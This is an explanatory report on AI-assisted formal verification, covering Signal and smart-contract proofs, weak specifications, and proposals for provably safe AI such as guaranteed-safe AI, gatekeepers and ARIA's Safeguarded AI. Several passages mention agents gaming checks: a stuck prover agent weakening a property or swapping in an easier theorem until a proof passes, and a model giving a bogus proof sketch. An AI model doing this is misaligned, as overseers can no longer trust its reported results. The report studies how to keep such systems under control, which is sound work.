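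### Signal and its 26,000 trusted lines

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents verified parts of libsignal, the code library behind the messaging app Signal. Google DeepMind aimed to prove more than the absence of crashes. The properties include forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals the current keys still cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes secret again some time after such a theft.

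People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while a team of prover agents worked without human guidance. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel, the part that checks each step, confirms it against the approved specification. A prover agent therefore can't succeed by replacing a hard theorem with an easy one.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, though *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the figure as "over three million". The proofs depend on about 26,000 trusted lines, which contain the security specifications and the rules for what each machine instruction does. By the larger figure, the agents wrote about 250 lines of proof for every trusted line, while the engineers who verified Dexter wrote 2.5 for every line of specification. The comparison is rough, because the Signal proofs deal with machine code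 and the agents may write longer proofs than a person would, but it suggests how much less effort a line of proof now takes.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks. The proofs cover a small program that uses libsignal for one-to-one conversations, not the whole library, and they exclude key generation. DeepMind proved less about protection against future quantum computers, showing only that the initial exchange of keys stays secret. That proof uses a symbolic model, which treats the encryption itself as unbreakable.

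To test the specification, the team put two historical bugs back into copies of the program. The system proved that each bug violates one of the security theorems. This is mutation testing with real programmers' mistakes, and it shows that the theorems can rule out faulty code. But the team knew about both bugs beforehand, so the test gives little evidence about whether the theorems cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

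Signal is also a favourable case because the specification could draw on definitions of secure messaging that cryptographers have developed over decades.

### What a 99.1% verification rate measured

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, examined what it means when an AI system's code is "verified". They had Claude Opus 4.7 solve 1,447 programming problems, ten times each, using a published method in which the model writes the program in Dafny and software then translates it into Python. Dafny's verifier accepted almost everything. The researchers then looked for postconditions, properties that must hold when a function finishes:

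| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Share that the verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to the separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The 1.9% in the headline comparison with 99.1% counts programs in which a postcondition names something defined in the specification file. It does not imply that the other 98% of the proofs were vacuous. A program can fail this test even if it states a useful property, such as "the result is twice the input", because the property is written directly into the program. It can also pass by naming a property that is always true. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

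The 5.3% is better evidence. The other 94.7% of accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition, so the verifier had checked properties such as termination but not whether the program's answer was right. The example in the prompt had no postcondition either, and the model may have copied it. The example did include some test cases, but Dafny assumes that such tests pass when it verifies a program and checks them only when the program runs. Most of the programs were good, but the evidence for this is that 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed the ordinary tests, not that the programs were verified.

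Vempaty and colleagues propose reporting three "surfaces" on which verified code can fail. The verifier may reject the proof, the proof may have no link to the specification, or the specification may not capture what the user wanted. Their system, VCG, rejects any program whose proof does not refer to the specification, which let them study mistakes in the specification more directly. Of 1,545 fully verified programs in one set of problems, 229 (14.8%) still failed hidden tests, as did 11.5% in an easier set. Some of these failures may come from errors in translation or in the tests.

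A correct program can also have a weak specification. Suppose a program must return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the answer is not negative. For the list 5, 3, 7, an answer of 0 would satisfy the specification. Of the 1,316 programs that had passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) passed stricter checks, which included trying each postcondition on right and wrong answers. Many of the programs seem to have been correct even though their specifications would have allowed wrong answers.

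### Where the bottleneck moved

Writing for Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They were responding to Boris Cherny, who had Claude formalize some of the code at Anthropic, where he is an engineer, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but object to treating such a run as evidence that the remaining code is correct when an AI system wrote the model, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviewed the model or the specification.

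A model written by AI may describe a different program from the one it was meant to describe. Researchers asked Claude to model how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method by which several computers agree on a shared record. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original Raft paper. Its model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real code.

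The theorem may also differ from what somebody meant. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from a benchmark that contains deliberate mistakes. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45, but the exercise gives the answer as 51. An AI system that translated the exercise into Lean made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the proof that 3ˣ⁺² = 51 is vacuous.

Having another AI system review the translation helps only partly. Tolmach and Klaus report that in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests AI-written specifications on concrete cases, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. *Beyond LLM Judge* describes a theorem that was translated back into ordinary language and passed such a review, even though its assumptions about the zeros of a function contradicted each other.

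Runtime Verification sells formal modelling, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. The measurements still support it, although newer AI systems may well score higher. Even with better systems, somebody has to decide what counts as correct. For a queue, they must decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived and whether other code may call back into the queue partway through an operation.

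Smart contracts have an advantage in modelling because KEVM and Certora's prover both start from the compiled contract, so no AI system has to translate it into a separate model. If a team needs a separate model, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the model and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This finds some differences with little effort, but doesn't prove that the model and program agree.

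### Inferring properties from the code they should judge

Researchers were using language models to write properties for smart contracts before the advances of 2026. PropertyGPT, an early system for Solidity, looked up properties that people had written for similar contracts and had a language model adapt them to a new one. *Agentic Specification Generator for Move Programs* (Fu, Xu and Kim, 2025) describes MSG, a tool that generates specifications from the code itself. MSG produced specifications that the Move Prover could verify for 300 of 357 functions (84%) from the core library of the Aptos blockchain. It reproduced 82% of the conditions that experts had written, and a third of its 876 clauses had no counterpart in the experts' specifications.

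MSG uses separate agents to propose different kinds of property, such as when a function must fail, which data it may change and what it must return. The Move Prover checks the proposals. If it finds a counterexample, a language model diagnoses the problem and revises the property. Once the proof succeeds, MSG deletes random pieces of the code to see whether the proof then fails, and uses the result to add missing clauses.

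This procedure is circular as a test of the code, because when a counterexample shows that the code and the property disagree, MSG changes the property. Suppose a generator of this kind is given the flawed token transfer code from the example in which Alice pays herself. When the prover reports the self-transfer as a counterexample, the generator can restrict its property to transfers between different accounts. The proof then succeeds even though the error is still in the code.

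A more thorough generator might add the clause "if the sender and recipient are the same, the balance rises by the amount sent". The prover would accept that too, but anybody who read the clause would see that it lets users create money by paying themselves. An inferred specification is therefore useful as a precise summary of what the code does, which a person can compare with what it ought to do. It can also catch later changes to a contract that is already correct. Fu and colleagues reasonably present MSG as help for developers who would otherwise write no specification. Deleting code to look for gaps does not remove the circularity of checking code against a specification inferred from it, for the same reason that mutation testing would have done little for Dexter.

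Published remedies use information from outside the code. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a method in which the specification comes from each algorithm's published standard and software translates the code into a separate model. The proof then compares that model with a specification that did not come from the code. The no-crash proofs for the 123 libraries also used outside information, in the form of entry points that people had written for fuzzing.

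PropertyGPT borrowed properties from other projects. This approach is limited because many properties don't transfer: about half of the 2,181 checks that Chen and colleagues collected from audited contracts were specific to a single protocol. A borrowed property might well have covered the sum of Balancer's pool tokens, but Certora had already proved that property.

People can also control the specification while agents write the proofs. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) applies this approach to a widely used compression library. Agents may propose changes to the specification, but a person must approve each one before the agents can use it in other proofs. Without that rule, an agent stuck on a proof could weaken the property until the proof succeeded. The project completed 22 proofs this way.

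Most DeFi protocols have no equivalent of a cryptographic standard, and none defines how Euler's donations should work. A description the developers write alongside the code is not independent enough. Dexter's English description, for example, included the unsafe choice of owner. The best outside source is usually the protocol's purpose, and Dexter's two economic properties follow from its purpose.

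### Bugs that a frontier model missed

Some people hope AI systems will soon find bugs so reliably that nobody needs proofs. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.8 code and design documents containing bugs its engineers already knew about.

Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions before they have calculated the results of recent ones, so they may accept a transaction based on an outdated balance. To make sure the sender can still pay the fee, Monad reserves 10 units of its currency, MON, in each account and, with some exceptions, reverts transactions that would cut into this reserve. The key property is fee solvency, which means that the sender of any accepted transaction can pay its fee when it runs; a violation would halt the blockchain.

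The engineers began proving this in Rocq before anyone had written the code. They soon found that the design checked only the sender's reserve, so a transaction from Bob could cause Alice's account to spend its reserve. The fix was to check every account whose balance had changed, apart from contracts.

| Bug | How the engineers learned of it | Claude Opus 4.8, without a formal specification |
|---|---|---|
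| The design checked only the sender's reserve | Proof about the design | Missed it |
| A change to the size of a reserve could leave fees unpaid | Proof about the design | Found it |
| The code relied on a provisional balance without recording that it had | A test computer crashed | Missed it |
| Storage code had undefined behaviour | Proof about the code | Missed it |

Claude did find a different and perhaps subtler bug in the design that checked only the sender. Category Labs cautions that the sample is too small to draw firm conclusions. The results also change quickly between model versions. Opus 4.6, the preceding version tested, missed the bug about changing reserves unless it attempted a proof, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

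The provisional balance is the most instructive of the four. The engineers had proved that the design was sound, but the code didn't follow it. Claude repeatedly missed the bug when given the code and the design document. When the engineers gave it the function's formal specification and asked for a proof sketch, it produced a bogus one. They then asked for a counterexample to the specification, and it found the bug without a proof. Category Labs reports that agents often spend days trying to prove a false statement, but find a counterexample immediately when asked for one. Teams should therefore ask for counterexamples before attempting a proof, much as they might run a fuzzer first.

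In the same project, a successful verification left out a needed property. The corrected design satisfied fee solvency, but an internal review later found that Monad was reverting some transactions unnecessarily. The engineers had not specified that it should revert a transaction only when a future fee is at risk. This omission, which is of the same kind as Balancer's, inconvenienced users, but nobody lost funds.

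AI systems may help to find such omissions too. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to look for bugs that break the unwritten rules of how a program should work, and the simplest worked best. When a model finds such a bug, a team can add the broken rule to its specification.

### What a person still has to review

According to *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), people can safely skip reading the proofs, helper lemmas, loop invariants and conditions attached to intermediate steps. Lean checks all of these, so an error in one of them can make a proof fail but can't make a false theorem pass. This protection doesn't cover the specification that represents the published standard, and the paper calls for careful human review and testing of it.

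For a smart contract, four things remain:

| For a person to review | Case in which it went wrong | What software can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The main properties | Balancer V2 | Mutants, old bugs and known wrong results that the properties should reject |
| Assumptions about other people's code | Uniswap V1 | A check that the assumptions don't contradict each other |
| The model of the language or machine | CertiK's placeholder for an Aptos library | Comparison of the model with real runs |
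| The code version and settings | KelpDAO | A comparison with what is running now |

Some teams also need to check their proof tools. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a string. For an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition returned an empty string, while the compiled version returned the whole original. Anyone who combined the two results could prove a contradiction, and from that any theorem. The fault was outside Lean's kernel and affects only proofs that rely on running compiled code. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* includes running compiled code among its trust assumptions. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes fuzzed a verified version of zlib and found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime.

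The amount of reading is manageable. If a reviewer gets through 100 lines an hour, Signal's 26,000 trusted lines take 260 hours, or about six and a half working weeks. Much of that reading only has to be done once, because other projects can reuse the rules for the processor's instructions. At the same pace, Dexter's 775 lines of specification take just under eight hours, and its two economic properties take about a minute.

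Several experts read Dexter's specification closely and still missed the flaw. Reviewers also have to look for missing properties, and the time this takes can't be predicted from the specification's length. Balancer's specification went three years without a property that can be stated in one sentence.

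## What provable safety for AI would have to specify

Some researchers want to control AI systems the way verification firms try to protect depositors, by writing down what a system must not do and proving that it can't. They published the best-known proposals in 2023 and 2024, before AI systems were writing millions of lines of proofs. They expected proofs to become easy to produce and gave much of their attention to what to prove.

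### Contracts that control machines

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) builds partly on smart contracts, which it generalizes to *provable contracts*. A provable contract controls a physical device through secure hardware, which checks that a formal specification is met before the device may act. A DNA synthesizer, for example, would fill an order only if the order came with a proof that it met the machine's safety rules. Similar contracts would govern drones, chip factories and GPUs, the processors that run most AI systems.

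The proposal has several layers. *Proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, is software that comes with a proof that it meets given specifications. *Provably compliant hardware* would run only software with such a proof. *Meta-contracts* would govern how people create and change other contracts, for instance by fixing a voting procedure, and the highest ones might encode basic human values. Because attackers could also target the hardware directly, chips would detect tampering and erase their secret keys.

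Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect the most powerful verified systems to be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Instead, a neural network would discover how to do a task. An AI system would then write ordinary code for it, or researchers would extract the method through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. This approach requires a specification, code and a proof, and in 2023 the code and the proof were the hard parts. They want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. People would need to understand only the specification and a proof checker of perhaps a few hundred lines, not the AI system or the proof.

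They argue that no other approach can guarantee control over AI systems more capable than people. However intelligent a system is, it cannot do what is provably impossible. They also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, under which every statement that is true in all models has a proof. Because computers have a finite number of states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it.

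The first targets would be properties that are easy to state and don't require a definition of harm. One is that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Others are that an AI system stops working after a fixed date, runs only in permitted places, or halts when a regulator stops supplying short-lived digital tokens.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave several such proposals a common name and structure. (Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors.) A guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee, which depends on three parts:

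- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* establishes whether the system meets the specification, according to the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

Without a world model, one can only prove statements about a system's inputs and outputs, such as "the synthesizer accepts no sequence on the banned list." Proving a statement about outcomes, such as "no sequence it accepts can be used to make a pathogen," requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

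In the formal definition, a policy π chooses the system's next action from its past observations and actions. The world model m takes a world state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range, such as above 0.9999.

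The world model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainties have no known probability. If all we know is that sellers fail to deliver between 1% and 5% of the time, the verifier has to cover the whole range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour similarly. The model would specify a set of things people might do, and the proof would have to hold for all of them.

Errors in the world model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

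(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The proposal therefore includes monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup if observations stop matching the model. Developers can also shorten the period each proof must cover.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The three parts have separate scales, so entries in the same row do not belong together.

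| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc testing |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language that a black-box AI system interprets | Standardized tests |
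| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize | Property-based tests with random variation |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks representing some human concepts | Fuzzing that observes only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and all audited by people | Fuzzing that also uses internal states |
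| 6 | – | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | The same search, aimed first at likely problems |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known bound on what remains after a finite time |
| 9 | – | – | Sound bound on the probability of failure, including formal proof |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

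Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. For formal proofs, level 9 is enough, because nobody has to read the proof. On these scales, Certora's 2022 proofs about Balancer would rate about level 9 for the verifier and level 3 for the specification.

### What the proof is about

A proof about "an AI system" may concern the software around a model, the model's answers, or the effects of its actions in the world. Today, people can formally specify much more about some of these than about others.

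The software around a model passes it messages, runs the code it writes and carries out its requests. Engineers can specify this software as they would a smart contract, because it is ordinary software. For example, they can require that no payment request reaches the bank without passing a check, or that private data never influences a message to an outsider. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small programming language for AI agents and a proof in Lean about how information can flow through their programs. The theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that generate and run code, because it applies to the interpreter that calls the model. It doesn't establish that the model's answers are good.

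A property of the model's own behaviour relates inputs to permitted outputs. For a small network that steers a drone, one might prove that the steering angle stays within a limit for all sensor readings in a certain range. Useful properties of a chatbot are much harder to put in this form. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the world, so the requirement needs a detailed world model. One could instead require that the chatbot never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful, but that needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

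A more limited option is to have the model prove individual answers, as in *Models that prove their own correctness* (2025) by Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme, lists that paper among the works behind the programme. Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36 is 12, and adds the equation 12 = 84 − 2 × 36. A simple program can confirm that 12 divides both numbers. The equation shows that any common divisor of 84 and 36 also divides 12, so none can be larger. A wrong answer would fail the check, however the model produced it. This works only for questions with a formal definition of a right answer.

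Properties about effects in the world require a world model, but the model can be small. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) treats a payment provider's records as the relevant part of the world and identifies what connects them to the records of an AI agent's software.

### An agent with $500 to spend

Suppose somebody asks an AI agent to book a trip and lets it spend up to $500. The property "never exceed the limit" is

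Σ aⱼ ≤ B

where B is the $500 and aⱼ is the total that merchants have charged under payment instruction j, including fees. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, the provider issues instructions that each have their own spending limit, such as single-use virtual cards. The agent's software keeps a ledger with a limit rⱼ for each instruction, and uⱼ is the limit that the provider has issued. The property then follows from

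aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ for every j, and Σ rⱼ ≤ B

Engineers can prove that the software keeps the ledger's total within B and never requests an instruction for more than the ledger records. They have to assume that the provider issues each instruction as requested, keeps the total charged under it, including fees and retries, within its limit, and accepts no charge without an instruction. If a hotel could add a late fee beyond the card's limit, the ledger would still be correct but the owner could pay more than $500. Dexter had a similar gap between the tokens it recorded and the tokens it held, but here the argument includes the condition that closes the gap.

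*TrustBound* (2026) describes other details that such software has to get right. Its ledger reserves money for each payment attempt in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two $300 payments could both be approved against the same $500. It rejects negative amounts, which could otherwise make room for extra spending. It also takes the price from the signed checkout, so the agent cannot get a $200 purchase approved as a $1 one. If a $300 allowance is withdrawn after the agent has claimed it, the $300 stays reserved because it may already be spent. The checks on amounts apply only to new entries, so any proof about the total has to assume that the old ones are correct.

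None of this depends on how the AI model behaves. A manipulated agent could waste the whole $500, but it could not spend $501.

"Never spend against the owner's interest" requires a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an event causes harm if the outcome is worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. With U as the value of an outcome to the owner and U₀ as the default value, a payment is harmful if

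U(payment) < U₀ and U(alternative) > U(payment) for some available alternative

The agent's payments should rarely be harmful, whichever of the plausible world models is right:

for every world model m in M, Pₘ(the agent makes a harmful payment) ≤ δ

where δ is the probability of harm that the owner will tolerate.

Whether an action counts as harmful depends heavily on the default it is compared with. Say the agent pays $400 for a flight that is worth $450 to the owner, a gain of $50. Another airline has an equally good seat for $300, which would have gained the owner $150. If the default is staying at home, with a gain of zero, the payment is harmless. If the default is the $100 gain that a careful traveller would typically achieve, the payment is harmful, because $50 is less than $100 and the cheaper seat was available. Ammann mentions limiting the probability of harm compared with doing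 nothing, and the $400 flight would satisfy such a specification.

| Assumptions about | "Never exceed the limit" | "Never spend against the owner's interest" |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | The owner chose the limit, and nobody else can change it | U matches what the owner wants, including wishes the owner never stated |
| Other parties | The provider enforces the limit on each instruction | M includes a correct description of prices, sellers and deliveries |
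| The agent | It has no other way to pay | The proof covers how it chooses, or a verifier checks each payment first |
| The starting point | Existing ledger entries are correct | U₀ is a fair comparison, and δ is acceptable |
| The tools | The compiler, database and prover work correctly | The same, plus any learned part of U or M |

An intermediate property would require each payment to match the owner's instructions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce by AI agents, treats this separately from spending limits. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) proposes a smart contract that pays only if a purchase falls within a mandate the owner has signed. The agent's credentials can also restrict the amount, the payees or categories, and the period. A mandate to buy a seat from any of three airlines for at most $350 would have ruled out the $400 flight without a model of the market,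 because the owner would already have decided what price was reasonable.

### Where the specifications and world models would come from

Researchers have begun using language models to turn ordinary instructions for AI agents into formal rules. *VeriGuard* (2025) takes a description of the agent and a security request in plain language, generates a policy program with formal constraints, and proves that the program satisfies them. The program then checks each of the agent's actions before it happens. Mondl and Maisel (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translate policy documents, prompts and descriptions of the agent's tools into Cedar, a language for access rules. A language model drafts and criticizes the rules, and a separate program without AI enforces them.

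The proof in such a system starts after plain language has been translated into formal properties. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of this research, therefore begins its list of research questions with how accurate that translation is and how this limits any later verification. The list also includes whether blocking unsafe actions one by one leads to a safe result for the whole task. For example, an agent might book a permitted outbound flight and then find that every return flight is over the limit.

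Dalrymple and colleagues describe several ways to obtain broader specifications. Engineers already write them by hand for robots that must avoid collisions. A whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can fully formalize what it means for a car's camera software to recognize a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to define. Engineers can also choose a property that is stricter than necessary, such as that the AI system has no incentive to influence the outside world. Another method is to learn people's preferences from data, though even unlimited data may fit several different sets of preferences.

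The paper acknowledges that a simple measure of harm may stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimizes for it, so specifications may have to be very accurate. It predicts that AI will help by suggesting specifications, criticizing them and finding cases where two candidates disagree. The $400 flight is such a case, because the owner has to choose between two defaults.

Engineers could write the world models, as they already do for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. For more complicated environments, language models could write them as readable programs for experts to audit. Another approach is to learn many candidate models from data and keep every one that the data support, so that the verifier can account for the remaining uncertainty. The most ambitious approach is to derive models from the laws of physics. One system could combine these approaches, using a rigorous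 model of its sensors and a less rigorous one of the people around it.

Ammann plans tools that help people express what they want and that show them edge cases and hidden assumptions. Under the plan, people affected by a system would also deliberate about acceptable risks, and researchers would study fair ways to combine their preferences.

For machines controlled by neural networks, Ammann proposes neural certificates, which are mathematical functions whose existence proves that the machine has the required property. For a swinging pendulum with friction, the function could be its energy. Showing that the energy never rises proves that the pendulum can't swing higher than its current energy allows, without calculating its path. AI would search for such functions for systems too complicated for people to analyse, and a small trusted program would check them.

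### Safeguarded AI in late 2026

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in 2027. According to Ammann, who now directs it, the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

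The programme later stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI because, as Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general models would probably acquire many of the necessary skills soon anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools for modelling and proof. By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and had shifted the emphasis to making society more resilient.

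According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the agency cancelled a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes. The first round's projects will continue to their scheduled end. Building a world model can take a lot of work. For one of these projects, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes.

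New money for applications is going to cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals, ARIA (2026), promises "mathematical proof that a system's behaviour is confined to its specification". ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* says that teams will work in eight-week sprints so that they can adjust their ambitions. The focus on security has some precedent. In HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

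Work on effects in the world continues mainly in the programme's theory projects. Alessandro Abate, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, leads an Oxford project on certifying AI agents in the world, which ARIA's *Funded projects* lists as active. The theory projects are meant to provide languages for proving that a controller, combined with a world model, meets its specification. Ammann hopes to extend the applications to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

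Companies are also concentrating on software and hardware. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes three recent announcements. Harmonic's AI agent fixed bugs in an arithmetic library and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. SF-Tensor is formalizing a low-level language for Nvidia's GPUs so that it can prove programs for them correct. &Truth plans to prove AI-written software correct. Its team includes Clark Barrett, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

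## Whether the contract failures count against provable AI safety

Tegmark and Omohundro built partly on smart contracts, and Windfall Trust's *Regulating AGI*, an essay in favour of provable contracts, calls them a generalization of the smart contracts in use today. The losses at real contracts are therefore a fair objection to the proposal. The argument has three premises:

1. Smart contracts are unusually easy to specify. They are short, exactly defined and deterministic (the same input in the same state always gives the same result), and their aim is often just "no one takes what is not theirs".
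2. Expert teams still left out properties that users needed.
3. An AI system that acts in the world is harder to specify than a contract.

If all this is true, specifications for such AI systems will probably leave out important properties more often, and proofs about them will protect people less.

### How far the comparison holds

A contract is easy to specify when only its own code and data matter. KEVM's rules describe what each Ethereum instruction does, and no comparable rules exist for a hospital or a city street. Balancer's rounding error involved only the contract's code and data, so its absence from the specification is good evidence for the argument against provable AI safety. Other losses began outside the contract, in a token's code at Uniswap and on a verifier's servers at KelpDAO. The engineers there faced the problem of modelling the outside world on a small scale, and an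 AI system would depend on far more outside parties.

The contract failures are a reason to expect omissions in specifications for AI, but they don't provide an estimate of how common those omissions will be, because nobody can calculate a failure rate for verified contracts.

Bad specifications also occur outside finance. The company Cryspen has partly verified libcrux, a cryptographic library. According to Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), the library's specification for one step of the encryption standard ML-KEM used the wrong rounding constant. Symbolic Software was in an angry dispute with Cryspen, but anyone can check the constant against the published standard. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* explains that the company documents which modules and properties it has proved. This list is useful, but it doesn't help when the specification itself is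 wrong. Balancer and Dexter had no published standard to copy from, and most AI systems will not have one either.

Whether an AI system is harder to specify than a contract depends on the property. "Never spend more than $500" is about as easy to specify as a property of a token's balances, but "never spend against the owner's interest" is much harder. One reason is that the money a contract can lose is mostly money it holds, so its specification can focus on its own data, whereas an AI system can harm things its specification doesn't describe.

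A commenter who strongly favours verified code gives an example from ordinary software in the discussion of an essay by Andrew Dickson. A programmer can prove that a program has no buffer overflows, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is far harder to prove that the program will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. The specification would have to cover every way other systems can break, or else forbid the program to affect anything, which would make it useless.

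The contract failures are a strong argument against broad promises about an AI system's effects, but only a weak one against proofs of narrow properties of the software around a model.

### The critics' case

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, disputes the broad promises mainly on the grounds that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that the program would not fail because of its own bugs, but not that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the program. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

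Dickson also doubts that anyone could build the necessary models. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data. Google's researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of a brain, so a whole brain at the same level of detail would take about 1.4 billion terabytes.

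Some harms are hard to define, let alone model. A genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so it is unclear whether a chatbot that "never misinforms" could show it.

Another objection is that someone who receives a valid proof about a machine, such as a DNA synthesizer, still has to establish that the machine in the room matches the one in the proof, down to its circuits. A person using a chatbot over the internet can't check for such a match at all. Smart contracts are easier to check because their compiled code is public.

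Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who declined to be a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving a DNA sequence harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that any sound verification system whose proofs a computer could list leaves some safe cases without a proof. This limit qualifies Tegmark and Omohundro's appeal to Gödel, because a property can be true of a particular system without following from the axioms that the verifier uses. Omohundro answered a similar objection in the discussion of Dickson's essay by saying that engineers don't need to verify every possible program, because they can design systems so that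 a proof is possible. This reply seems sufficient. The contract cases give no reason to worry about the limit, since Balancer's and Dexter's specifications failed because of the properties their authors chose, not because a true property had no proof.

### Bounds instead of exact predictions

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) accepts that no model matches the world exactly, but denies that safety requires an exact match. A model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. If a machine fails at 80 degrees, it is enough to know that its temperature stays below 50, without predicting the exact temperature or measuring everything that affects it. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows everything that can happen and some things that can't.

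Ammann applies this to viruses. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, one could check every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any could let the virus in. This doesn't require predicting the course of an illness. The test would be conservative, so it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann acknowledges that the full biosecurity plan is beyond current capabilities.

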